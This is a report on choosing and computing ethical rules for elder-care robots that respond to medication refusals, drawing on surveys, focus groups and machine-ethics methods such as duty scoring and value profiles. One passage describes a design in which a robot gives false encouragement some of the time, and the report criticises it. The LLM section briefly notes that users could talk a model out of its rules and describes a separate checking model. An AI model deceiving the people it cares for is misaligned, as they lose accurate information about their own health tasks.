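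The respondents read about Annie, who refuses a prescribed medicine and will fall ill without it. The researchers varied the illness across eight non-fatal conditions, which they chose by disability weight, a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The weights ran from 0.003 to 0.778. For each condition, respondents marked which of 12 robot actions were permissible. Six concerned privacy, including doing nothing, recording the refusal, and telling a trusted person or the doctor. The other six concerned autonomy and ranged from accepting the refusal or repeating the request to physically restraining Annie.

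Respondents also ranked each set of six by how badly the actions violated privacy or autonomy. To measure agreement, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if there is no agreement at all. You add up the ranks that each action received and see how far the totals spread out. With *m* people ranking *n* actions, and *S* as the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total:

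W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Suppose three people rank three actions. If they all give the order 1, 2, 3, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If one of them reverses the order, the totals are 5, 6 and 7, so S drops to 2 and W to 0.11.

The respondents' rankings had a W of 0.64 for autonomy and 0.37 for privacy. In a group this large, W is almost equal to the average correlation between two people's rankings. People therefore had a fairly similar idea of what restricts someone's freedom, but often disagreed about which disclosures are worse. This disagreement is a problem for the medication refusal case, in which the robot's main alternative to asking again is to tell someone.

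More than 75% of respondents gave the same answer on about half of the 96 pairs of action and condition. This is modest agreement, since the majority answer to a yes-or-no question always gets at least 50%. The researchers had hoped for rules that almost everyone accepts, but nearly a quarter of respondents would disagree with a rule that had 76% support. Differences in how respondents ranked the actions by invasiveness did not explain the disagreement, since agreement was no higher after the researchers accounted for each person's ranking.

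They still drew five rules from the results. The reasoning behind some of them has a gap, because it moves from what respondents said a robot *may* do to what it *should* do.

| Rule | What respondents agreed on | Does the rule follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeat the request | Repeating it is very acceptable and does not violate autonomy | No, since permission to ask again is not a duty to ask again |
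| Never restrain the person | Restraint is unacceptable for all eight conditions | Yes |
| Take some action rather than none, and always do so in acute schizophrenia | Doing nothing is less acceptable than the mildest step, and unacceptable in acute schizophrenia | Only for acute schizophrenia |
| If the condition is severe, record the refusal and tell the doctor, a trusted person or both | Some loss of privacy is acceptable for the three most severe conditions | No, since the robot may tell someone but need not |
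| Never constrain the person's autonomy if the condition is less severe | Most restrictions are unacceptable for the four least severe conditions | Yes, for those restrictions |

The survey therefore supports prohibitions better than duties. It gives designers quite clear grounds for leaving out restraint, but it doesn't show that a robot should repeat its request to a man who has asked it to stop mentioning his vitamins. The last two rules also cover only seven of the eight conditions, leaving out the fourth most severe.

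Another difficulty is that two of the three most severe conditions, acute schizophrenia and severe depression, can affect a person's judgement. Respondents who wanted the robot to tell a doctor may have been thinking about how ill Annie would become, or may have doubted that she could decide for herself. A robot would need to distinguish between these reasons, because someone at risk of severe Parkinson's symptoms may fully understand the choice.

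The researchers suggest that people would agree more about a real robot in a specific setting, because the story left out many details. This is plausible, and anyone running such a survey for an actual product could test it with little extra effort.

### What younger respondents can say about old age

The oldest respondent in the Annie survey was 67. The researchers had argued for consulting patients, families, caregivers and health professionals, but few of their respondents worked in health care, and the sample was far younger than most people who would live with a care robot. Soares and colleagues had a somewhat older sample, averaging 39, but only 11.5% of participants said they had ever needed care assistance themselves.

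These people can tell a designer what the public would find shocking. Some can also speak as relatives, since 44% of participants in the study by Soares and colleagues had looked after someone at home. They are much less able to say how it feels to hear the same reminder every morning for two years, or what someone would give up to avoid moving into a nursing home.

The ACCOMPANY groups show that other people can misjudge what older people want. Carers tended to expect older people to have trouble accepting a robot, yet the older participants did not question its presence and discussed what it should and should not do. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, were surprised that the older people's groups were the most open to a robot that monitors health and reports to professionals, since their own privacy was at stake. Rules based on a younger sample's answers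 could easily give older people more privacy than they want in one respect and less in another. Asking older people the same questions and reporting their answers separately would help prevent this.

### Older people and their carers

In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues report that the ACCOMPANY project held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The participants were 55 older people (aged 62 to 95), 30 informal carers (such as relatives and friends) and 38 formal carers (paid professionals). All the groups discussed the same four stories about an older person living with a robot.

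In one story, Marie has leg ulcers and needs to move about, but she ignores the robot's suggestions to walk and tells her nurse that she is more active than she is. In another, Louis falls about once a week and usually gets up by himself. He does not let the robot alert his daughters-in-law, and after one fall he lies on the floor for hours and develops a bladder infection.

Participants usually looked for a compromise before they chose between values. Older people proposed trying things out, informal carers relied on persuasion, and formal carers talked about negotiating. One suggestion was to let Marie move her walks so they did not interrupt her television programmes. If no compromise worked, the older participants tended to think the person's own wishes should prevail. Formal carers were the least willing to give way, partly because spending more time with one client leaves less for others.

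Falls were the main exception. In all the groups, most participants thought the robot should call for help if Louis could not get up, whatever he had told it. They were happy to give him some time first, and one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes. They would also let him choose whom the robot called, but not turn the alarm off completely. They did not agree on exactly when it should sound.

This gives a workable pattern for medicines, in which the person chooses how long the robot waits and whom it contacts, within limits that depend on the danger. The pattern may not fit every refusal, because the groups were discussing a man who needs help getting off the floor. Someone who refuses insulin may not want help at all, and calling a nurse does not entitle her to override the refusal.

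Participants were stricter about persuasion by robots than by people. Many liked reminders about medicine, but some worried that a machine that never tires could wear a person down. They wanted a human to do most of the explaining and coaxing. This does not quite fit the survey finding that people hold robots and humans to the same standard. Perhaps people do apply the same standard, that pressure must stop short of coercion, but think a robot is worse at noticing when it has gone too far.

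Older people can also be paternalistic about other older people. In the third story, a lonely man named Frank has a daughter who wants him to join an online fishing forum. One French participant in an older people's group suggested showing him the forum and pretending that it had come up by accident. The same participant might well object to being tricked this way at home. Asking people what a robot should do for Frank therefore can't replace asking what they would want it to do for them.

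### What a robot may tell others

The groups distinguished between possible recipients of the information. Several older participants were content for a nurse to learn what the robot had recorded, and one saw no point in having the robot otherwise. A few objected strongly, and one called the monitoring "Big Brother-ish". The groups gave family members a weaker claim to the information. One older participant in Britain thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should hear if he fell and could not get up, but should not learn anything too personal.

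It also mattered which relatives were involved. Jenkins and Draper found that some participants wanted Louis's sons to make the decisions, although his daughters-in-law did much of the caring. A rule to "tell the family" would not specify which relative to tell, so the robot needs the name of a person Louis has chosen.

People without a robot can tell a nurse that they have taken their tablets when they have not. This may be unwise, but adults are generally free to do it, and a robot that reports every refusal would take that freedom away only from people who have robots. Nurses should therefore not use the robot's records to catch patients lying. One formal carer proposed that Marie and her carer look at a printout together, as a less invasive alternative to having the robot announce that Marie had ignored it three times. Jenkins and Draper suggest letting people decide in advance what happens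 to their information and review these decisions from time to time. People might, for example, let a carer look at the information only when they are present.

Carers have interests of their own. When Louis was ill, his daughters-in-law took turns staying with him, so his choice about the alarm affected them too. Jenkins and Draper argue that an older person's trivial interests should sometimes give way, for example if online gambling could leave relatives with debts. But some formal carers suspected that Louis's family was more worried about the inheritance. When designers ask relatives what the robot should do, they should also ask how the answer would affect those relatives.

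The groups provide limited evidence. Most participants came from the project's existing user panels, the ethicists had written the stories to bring out conflicts, and no participants had to live with the rules they proposed. The project's robot was also intended for people without significant cognitive impairment, and some participants said they would give less weight to the choices of someone with dementia.

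### Wishes that hardship has lowered

People often adjust what they want to what they can get, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. A man who has lived alone for years may say that he does not want company, and a resident whom staff have never consulted may say that she doesn't mind who sees her records. A robot that learned these preferences and acted on them would help to preserve the conditions that produced them.

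Frank's story raised this problem. Many participants thought someone should encourage him to try the forum, but also recognised that some people like being alone. One knew three people in their nineties, two very outgoing and one who would not go out, and said they had been like that all their lives. A person's history can help show whether a wish to be alone is their own. If Frank has always kept to himself, it probably is, but a man who stopped seeing people when he could no longer manage the stairs may mainly need a lift.

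Fear can lower people's demands as well. One informal carer suggested that older people sign an agreement to have the robot instead of going into a care home. Someone afraid of going into a care home might accept any amount of monitoring, so their signature would be little evidence of how much they value privacy. An older participant, by contrast, thought that Marie owed the robot some attention, but only assuming that nobody had forced her to have it.

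It is better to improve the person's options and ask again than to let experts decide. Anyone can dismiss an inconvenient wish as adaptive, and carers in the groups were already inclined to see older people as stubborn. The capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, can help with this. It focuses on what people are actually able to do and be, such as whether they are healthy, can move about and can control their surroundings. If a resident says she is happy for the robot to report everything, staff can first make sure that she could say no without losing any help.

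### Care staff and people with dementia

For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people with a background in health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each watched videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or assisted with walking. Participants rated the ethics of all four highly, averaging between about 5.8 and 6.5 out of 7. Walking aids scored highest, and participants often associated them with patients' autonomy and dignity.

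The written answers are more useful for choosing rules. Participants worried that staff would lose the skill of taking vital signs by hand, and that patients would lose the human contact that comes with it. Several asked who would be responsible if a robot made a mistake. In both groups, many doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's wards, where patients might not understand them. When fairness came up, Americans tended to mention biased algorithms, while Mexicans and Chileans mentioned whether hospitals and patients could afford the robots. A designer who asks carers to rate "fairness" from 1 to 7 will not find out which of these concerns they mean.

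These carers judged videos, and the differences between the robots were small. Londoño and colleagues did not ask them to weigh one value against another, so their ratings cannot determine when a robot should report a refusal. The ratings are better evidence of what carers would want a care home to protect when it introduces a robot, such as time with patients and a clear chain of responsibility.

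The wishes of people with dementia are the hardest to learn from any of this work. The patient in the story by Soares and colleagues had no cognitive problems, and participants took the people in the ACCOMPANY stories to be of sound mind. The 2026 study of robots for people who become disoriented at home comes closer to their situation. One of its questions, whether a person prefers to be told or asked, is a good one for people with dementia because it is concrete, and they may be able to answer it even if they could not rank autonomy against safety. Their reactions to a reminder are also evidence of what they want, but a calm reaction is not enough to establish consent.

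### Asking people, and acting when they disagree

A nursing home that wants rules for how a robot responds when residents refuse medicine should start by asking the residents. A member of staff should talk to each one without relatives in the room and ask about specific situations. For example, if you refuse your water tablet, should the robot ask again, and how long should it wait? Who may it tell? Would your answers change if missing the tablet could put you in hospital? A clinician should explain the facts about each medicine beforehand so that residents aren't guessing about the danger.

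Asking people for their reasons is also useful. Someone who says "I don't want to bother the nurse" needs a different response from someone who says "I don't want the nurse to know", although both answers would lead to the same setting. The home should repeat the conversation after people have spent a few weeks with the robot, because they may find they dislike something they agreed to. Staff and relatives should then say what the proposed rules would require of them, such as answering the phone at night.

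Ethicists can check the draft for conflicts and for pressure on residents. Public surveys help set outer limits. If nearly everyone rejects restraint, the home should not allow it just because one family asks for it.

People will still disagree, and who should settle the matter depends on what they disagree about.

| Disagreement | Who settles it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous it is to miss a dose | The clinician who prescribes the medicine | Refers each refusal to a nurse until there is an answer |
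| How often to ask again | The person cared for | Follows that person's choice |
| Who may learn of a harmless refusal | The person cared for | Tells only the people whom that person has named |
| Who answers calls | The people who would have to answer them | Calls only those who have agreed |
| Whether to raise an alarm about a dangerous refusal | The person and the clinician together, before the robot starts work | Waits for the agreed time, then calls the agreed contact |

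If the person and the clinician cannot agree about the alarm, the home should leave that medicine to human staff. It should not install a secret alarm or let the robot ignore a danger that staff believe they have a duty to notice. A relative who finds the person's choices too demanding can refuse to take the calls, but refusing does not give the relative control of the robot's other rules.

The robot can store a setting for each resident, so the home does not need to average people's answers or vote on everything. Suppose 12 of its 20 residents want the nurse to hear about every refusal and the other eight want her to hear only about dangerous ones. Under a majority rule, the robot would needlessly report all of those eight residents' refusals against their wishes. The home needs a common rule only where one person's setting affects others. If some residents like the robot to discuss their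 tablets in the lounge and others find this embarrassing to listen to, it can have those conversations in people's rooms.

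## Turning values into a decision the robot can compute

A night assistant can follow the instruction "Tell the nurse if it's serious", but a robot needs a definition of "serious", a way to measure it, and a rule for how much loss of privacy it justifies. So even after residents, staff and clinicians agree on how the robot should treat a refusal, a programmer still has to turn their agreement into something a computer can calculate.

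The most developed method comes from Susan and Michael Anderson. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) groups their medicine reminder, EthEl, with two of their other programs: MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas, and GenEth, which helps ethicists work out principles in any field. All three learn from examples which of two actions is ethically preferable.

### Scoring the actions

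The Andersons begin with the features of an action that matter morally, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. The robot has a prima facie duty to minimise or maximise each feature. Every action gets a whole number for each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Because the duty is to minimise harm, a positive score for harm means that the action helps to prevent it.

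Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the example of a person who refuses a medicine and will come to some harm without it. If the robot keeps quiet, it violates the duty to minimise harm by one degree and satisfies the duty to respect autonomy by one degree. The Andersons write this as (−1, 1). If the robot notifies an overseer, such as a nurse, the scores are (1, −1). Subtracting one action's scores from the other's gives the duty differentials:

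notify − keep quiet = (1 − (−1), −1 − 1) = (2, −2)

Notifying is therefore two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. These differences don't cancel out, because the scoring doesn't treat a degree of harm as equal to a degree of autonomy. The robot also needs a principle for deciding which combinations of differences justify notifying.

### Learning a principle from agreed cases

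In the Andersons' method, a principle is a list of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for one or more differentials, and an action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. Ethicists supply cases on which they agree, and GenEth finds clauses that fit those cases using inductive logic programming. This kind of machine learning searches for logical rules that cover every example labelled positive and none labelled negative.

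GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it favours every action over every other. It then raises the minimums until the principle gives no wrong answers. If this also rules out a right answer, GenEth adds a clause to bring it back.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) demonstrates this with a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the ethicist says the car should not interfere. To handle this case, GenEth needs only one minimum, set to rule out large losses of autonomy. In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no reason, and the ethicist says the car should take over. Taking over is also a large loss of autonomy, so GenEth adds a clause that allows it when it keeps the car in its lane.

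Sometimes the ethicist gives different answers to two cases that have the same scores. Either one answer is wrong, or the scores have left something out and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. For medicines, a designer might discover this way that it matters whether the person has agreed to let the robot tell someone.

The Andersons say they have proved that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact, although giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores would be simpler. With weights, several small gains can outweigh one serious violation, whereas a clause can set a minimum for each duty. Clauses also make decisions easier to explain, since someone can look up which clause the robot used and which cases produced it.

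### The medication principle, with three worked cases

For medication reminders, the Andersons and an ethicist scored each action from −1 to 1 on minimising harm, from −2 to 2 on maximising benefit, and from −1 to 1 on respecting autonomy. The differentials can therefore be twice as large. According to the principle that GenEth learned, the robot should notify the overseer if at least one of these conditions holds:

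- the harm differential is at least 1
- the benefit differential is at least 3
- the harm differential is at least −1, the benefit differential is at least −3 and the autonomy differential is at least −1

The last condition mainly covers cases where notifying takes away little or none of the person's autonomy, for example because they asked the robot to do it.

The table applies the principle to three refusals and lists the scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. Only the harm and autonomy scores in the first row come from the Andersons. The medicines, the benefit scores and the other two rows are illustrative.

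| Refused medicine | Notify | Keep quiet | Differentials | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, which prevents harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notifies, because harm is at least 1 |
| A vitamin of modest benefit | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Accepts the refusal, because harm is below 1, benefit is below 3 and autonomy is below −1 |
| A drug that would let a very stiff person walk to lunch | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notifies, because benefit is at least 3 |

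The loss of autonomy is the same in all three rows, the largest the scale allows. In the last row, a big enough benefit justifies telling the nurse even if the person knows exactly what she is giving up. Many of the older people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups would probably object, since they tended to put the person's own wishes first. The minimum of 3 in the principle is a moral judgement, and a nursing home that disagrees can change it. If the home raised the minimum to 5, which no differential can reach, benefit alone would never be a reason to notify the nurse.

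The principle can also favour an action that is worse on every duty. Suppose notifying has differentials of (−1, −3, −1), making it worse than keeping quiet on all three duties. It still meets the last condition, so the principle favours it. The reverse comparison gives (1, 3, 1), which also qualifies, so the robot would treat the two actions as tied and could choose either. GenEth leaves each minimum as low as its training cases allow, so those cases cannot have included one like this. Anyone who reads the principle carefully can find the problem and add the missing case, which would be much harder with a trained neural network.

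### Running a whole robot on duties

A care robot usually has more than two options. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a version for Nao, a small humanoid robot that can do six things: charge its battery, remind someone about medicine, engage with them, warn them if they don't comply, notify an overseer, or look for a task. Its seven duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm, do good, avoid leaving the person without interaction, respect autonomy, and prevent the person from staying immobile for too long.

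The robot works out the scores from ten things it can perceive. Two are whether its battery is low and whether it is fully charged. The others are whether a reminder is due, whether it has given one, whether the person has refused the medicine, whether they have been immobile for a long time, whether they are engaged, whether there has been no interaction, whether it has warned them, and whether they ignored the warning.

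The table shows how each action scores in one of the researchers' examples, presumably when a reminder is due. It leaves out three duties (harm, non-interaction and immobility) because every action scores 0 on them.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
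| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot compares the actions in pairs, ranks them using its principle and performs the highest-ranked one, which here is the reminder. Reminding is two degrees better than charging on commitments and two degrees worse on readiness. It is also two degrees better than seeking a task on commitments and two degrees worse on doing good. The principle gives the commitment priority in both cases. The robot repeats the whole calculation about ten times a second, so it can change its action almost as soon as something happens.

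Scores can also change while the robot waits. Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot that reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this because little is at stake. Later the harm score goes up, because a doctor has said that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. The robot applies the same principle as before and now reminds him again. He ignores it, so the robot explains the problem and, when he still doesn't answer, tells a nurse.

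That harm score depends on information from the doctor that the robot could not have got by watching the resident. The robot can also count glasses of wine, but it needs a doctor to tell it why the fourth one matters for this patient. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons explain that heavy drinking might be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with the person's medicines. Even a good principle will produce a bad decision if someone enters the wrong score.

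In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz used the method in a simulated robot and a physical one. They expect ethicists to agree on enough cases, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. The survey about Annie's refusal supports this for physical restraint but not for privacy.

### A value profile for each person

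GenEth produces one principle for everybody. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects to this and to the Andersons' reliance on ethical experts. Misselhorn also finds the duties too coarse. They do not separate physical health from mental well-being, and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data the robot collects.

In Misselhorn's alternative, the framework of values is fixed, but the robot learns how much each value matters to its user. To build the framework, researchers interview people about what matters to them in care and sort the answers using the capability approach. They then write everyday scenarios in which these values conflict. One is about how often, and how insistently, the robot should intervene when someone has not moved for a while. Another is about whether it should constantly send medical readings to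 a hospital.

When the robot arrives, it goes through a training phase in which it presents the scenarios as text and the user chooses what it should do in each one. It uses these choices to build a value profile, which records the user's values and their ranking. It keeps adjusting the profile as the user tells it whether its decisions were right. Misselhorn prefers this to a neural network that learns morality from data without any framework, because such a network would be too hard to predict and explain in someone's home.

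The article is a plan for such a robot and does not specify the calculation. One simple method is to give each value a weight. Suppose Rosa and Karl are both clear-minded, live alone and refuse the same blood-pressure tablet. Rosa's profile gives health a weight of 2, autonomy 5 and privacy 4. Karl worries about having a stroke, and his profile gives health 5, autonomy 2 and privacy 1. The robot scores each possible response on each value, multiplies each score by the value's weight and adds up the results.

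| Response | Health | Autonomy | Privacy | Rosa's total | Karl's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | −2 |
| Ask again in an hour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phone the nurse | 1 | −1 | −1 | −7 | 2 |

The robot accepts Rosa's refusal and phones the nurse about Karl's. If Karl then complains about the call, the robot might raise his weight for privacy from 1 to 3. His totals become 0, 3 and 0, so the next time he refuses, it asks again in an hour. But Karl may have complained only because the nurse was short with him that day. The robot should check with him before it changes his profile, especially if the change could delay help.

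Some evidence suggests that people want different things from the same robot. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents wanted to choose whether a robot would only remind them about therapy or also walk there and back with them. Residents, relatives and staff agreed that autonomy should come before care, and one relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". But staff had a reservation about letting residents walk back alone, where they put safety first because they might not be able to find them afterwards. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) points to smaller choices of the same kind, such as whether a device asks before recording a dose or records it automatically and lets the user undo the entry. Some users may find automatic recording helpful and others intrusive.

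Misselhorn intends the value profile for one person in a private home, but even there it should not determine every decision. If the robot decided only by a weighted sum, Rosa's strong preference for privacy could stop it from calling anyone about a dangerous refusal that she has never discussed with her doctor.

### Testing different settings on the same refusal

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that combines adjustable values with expert judgement. The simulated resident keeps postponing and then acknowledging the robot's reminders to take medicine, but never takes it. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose in a log that a carer reads several times a week, or alert the carer immediately.

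The robot starts with two fixed rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report anyone who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It can break a rule only if the most similar cases in its memory support doing so and breaking the rule fits its "character". An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years of experience judged those cases. The character consists of three settings: how much the robot favours autonomy, how much it favours well-being, and how much risk it will accept.

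Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters. The table shows how three of them behaved.

| The robot's character | Painkiller, no earlier doses missed | Painkiller, two earlier doses missed | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding | Alerts the carer at once |
| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Records the missed dose after two more reminders | Records it after one more reminder | Alerts the carer at once |
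| Favours well-being, accepts risk | Reminds again, then alerts the carer | Alerts the carer at once | Alerts the carer at once |

The settings made no difference for insulin, because the practitioner's judgements supported the rule to report, but they mattered a lot for painkillers, where a mistake is less serious. This is a sensible way to divide the decision, and it would deal with Rosa's dangerous refusal.

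The robot that favours autonomy and avoids risk is obviously flawed because it never stops asking. Its low tolerance for risk prevents it from recording the dose and moving on. In the autonomy formula, the penalty grows by 0.1 with each extra reminder, while the penalty for a report is 0.7, so the robot can remind someone seven times before a reminder scores as badly as a report. Someone who chose this setting because they wanted to be left alone would be surprised. People should therefore see what a robot would do in several situations before they choose its settings, since they can learn little from the name of a value.

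Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 to 5 and mostly gave scores between 3 and 5. One gave the fourth robot, which had moderate settings, a 2 for repeatedly asking about a painkiller. The same ethicist thought the robots favouring autonomy should sometimes have gone against the practitioner's judgement. We cannot infer how real people would react from two raters and a simulated resident who never gets angry. The settings are also crude. For example, no combination makes the robot report a missed painkiller immediately but only log a missed blood-pressure tablet.

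### Simulating what each action would lead to

In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Alan Winfield describes his method of giving a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which he calls a consequence engine. The robot uses it to predict what would happen after each of its possible next moves, including what other people and robots would do. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot does, it chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human, even if this means bumping into them.

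Winfield tested this with a small robot and a virtual hole in the floor. A second robot stood in for a human and headed straight for the hole. The first robot left its route and got in the way every time, so the stand-in always turned aside. Winfield then added a second stand-in, so that two were in danger at about the same time. In 33 runs the robot saved one of them 16 times, both of them 3 times and neither of them 14 times. It often failed because it started towards one, detected the other and kept changing direction until it was too late to save either.

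This could also happen to a care robot that reconsiders its decision ten times a second. If two residents call out, the robot may do better to go to one of them and stick with that choice unless something important changes.

Simulation is well suited to physical danger, such as a person walking towards a wet floor, but much less useful when someone refuses medicine. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that simulating events does not reveal whether an action threatens someone's autonomy. They also doubt that it can capture privacy within a small group, such as a family and its health workers. For example, a simulation might predict that a daughter will hear about her father's refusal, but not whether he will feel betrayed.

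### Learning from a teacher or from several theories

A robot can also learn its rules while it works. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes an imagined care-home robot, Hal, and its human teacher, Robin. A resident, Carla, asks Hal to fetch her insulin that belongs to another resident, Dave. Hal has not faced this situation before, so it asks Robin. Robin wants to know whether Dave has diabetes, because if he does, taking his insulin could harm him.

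Like GenEth, the system uses inductive logic programming. From six labelled examples it learns that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the robot knows that this person is not diabetic. The rule rightly defaults to caution when information is missing. But it would let Hal take insulin from a non-diabetic resident without asking, because none of the examples mentioned whether the owner had agreed. A human teacher might leave out consent because the need for it seems obvious.

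In another example, Hal learns that it is unethical to help a resident with COVID-19 leave their room. It later applies this to Sara, who tested positive two days earlier and wants to go to the gym. It refuses to help her and explains why. Dyoub and colleagues say a shortage of training examples is one of their main difficulties. Inductive logic programming can learn from few examples, but what the robot learns then depends a good deal on which ones the teacher chooses.

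In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues avoid committing the robot to a single view of ethics. In their example, a Nao robot gives feedback to an older adult who is practising sorting pills. The robot has to decide whether to be honest about mistakes or give false encouragement to keep the person going.

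The researchers collected answers from 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts. They used the public's answers for a set of cases representing ordinary morality, and the experts' answers for five sets representing utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Someone selects one of the six sets in advance, and the robot looks for the case in it that best matches the person's performance (acceptable or poor) and mood (calm or frustrated).

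Each case gives every action a probability based on the survey answers, and the robot makes a random choice weighted by those probabilities. If a case gave deception a probability of 60%, the robot would deceive the person about six times in ten. This treats disagreement about lying as a reason to lie some of the time. The Andersons' view that machines should not act on their own where ethicists disagree seems much safer, especially because someone who hears false praise may later sort their real pills wrongly. Chen and colleagues still planned to test their design with people. It could be useful for studying how people react to different ethical theories, but a nursing home should not use it to decide when to tell residents the truth.

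### Comparing the methods

| Method | Can people see why the robot acted? | Does it fit the individual? | What must the robot perceive or be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Andersons' principle | Yes, by tracing the action to a clause and its cases | Only through the scores, since everyone gets the same principle | The refusal, and the harm and benefit at stake |
| Misselhorn's value profile | Yes, if the robot shows the profile and every change to it | Yes, and it keeps adapting | The same facts, and what the person thinks of its decisions |
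| Winfield's simulation | Partly, by inspecting the predicted outcomes | Only if the model of the person is accurate | Where people are, where they are going and what is dangerous |
| Rules from a teacher | Yes, because the rules are short and readable | Not yet, though Dyoub and colleagues plan to add preferences | Every fact in a rule, such as whether someone has diabetes |
| Cases from several theories | Partly, because the case is visible but chance picks the action | Only through mood and performance | How well the task is going and whether the person is frustrated |

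For medicines, the Andersons' method is the easiest to inspect and Misselhorn's fits the individual best. The simulation by Ramanayake and Nallur suggests that the two can be combined. A clinician could set the harm score for each medicine, and a short written principle could require the robot to call someone when that score is high. When the score is lower, the robot would use the person's profile to decide how often to ask and whom to tell. If the robot moves around, simulation is worth adding to prevent collisions and falls.

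All of these methods depend on facts that may be hard to get. Dennis and Fisher observe that researchers who test ethical robots tend to gather evidence in very simple ways or supply the facts themselves. Ramanayake and Nallur, for instance, assume that their robot can tell fairly accurately whether the resident has taken the medicine. In a real home, a resident may hide a tablet in their cheek, or say they will take it later when they don't intend to.

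The robot can get some of these facts by asking. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot in a smoker's home might check that the smoker knows the risks, and then let them smoke in peace. If someone refuses a tablet, the robot could similarly ask whether they mean "not now" or "not at all" and whether they know what the tablet is for. The answers won't always be true, but they are better evidence of what the person wants than an untaken tablet.

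## Giving written moral rules to robots run by language models

A nurse can type "Tell the nurse if it's serious" into a robot run by a large language model, and the robot will act on it. Nobody has to score harms or write clauses first, because the model interprets "serious" anew each time. The nurse may not find out how the model interprets the word until it gets a case wrong.

### From a spoken request to a movement

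Google DeepMind's current system uses two models, as Parada explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). A reasoning model takes in the spoken request and the camera images, talks to the person, breaks the task into steps and checks whether each step has succeeded. It sends the steps to an action model, which turns words and images into motor commands. If someone asks a humanoid robot to put the watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

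Other designs give the model a fixed list of actions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) does this in a simulated hospital room. The model receives a description of its role, a list of 11 skills such as picking up an object, and the positions of three patients, a nurse, a visitor and the equipment. Given an order, the model either declines or names a skill and the object or place to use it on. A program then reports that the robot has carried out the action, and the model can choose another skill.

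A menu of skills limits the damage a bad choice can do, since a robot with no skill for holding people down cannot restrain anyone. But a robot that can only move and speak can still tell the wrong person that someone refused to take a tablet.

### Where a rule can go

Developers can build a rule into a model through training. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about safety constraints before answering. In *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, they report that this gave the best results so far on their tests of whether models keep to such constraints. But a nursing home can't retrain a model for each resident, and it would struggle to check what the training had changed.

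Written instructions are much easier to change because they are text that the model receives with every request, like StretchBot's rule against repeating an offer of help. Anyone can read them, and a nurse could edit them quickly. But the model also receives what people say to it as text, so a persistent relative may be able to get it to ignore a rule.

A second model can check the plan before the robot carries it out. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) propose a separate "safety brain" that compares each planned action with the rules and blocks any that break them. They tested the checking step but did not build the whole system. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a companion robot with a similar division. One model talks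 to residents and picks from a limited set of actions, while another monitors the camera feed for falls and interrupts everything else if it detects one. The second model can also make mistakes, so adding it does not guarantee safety.

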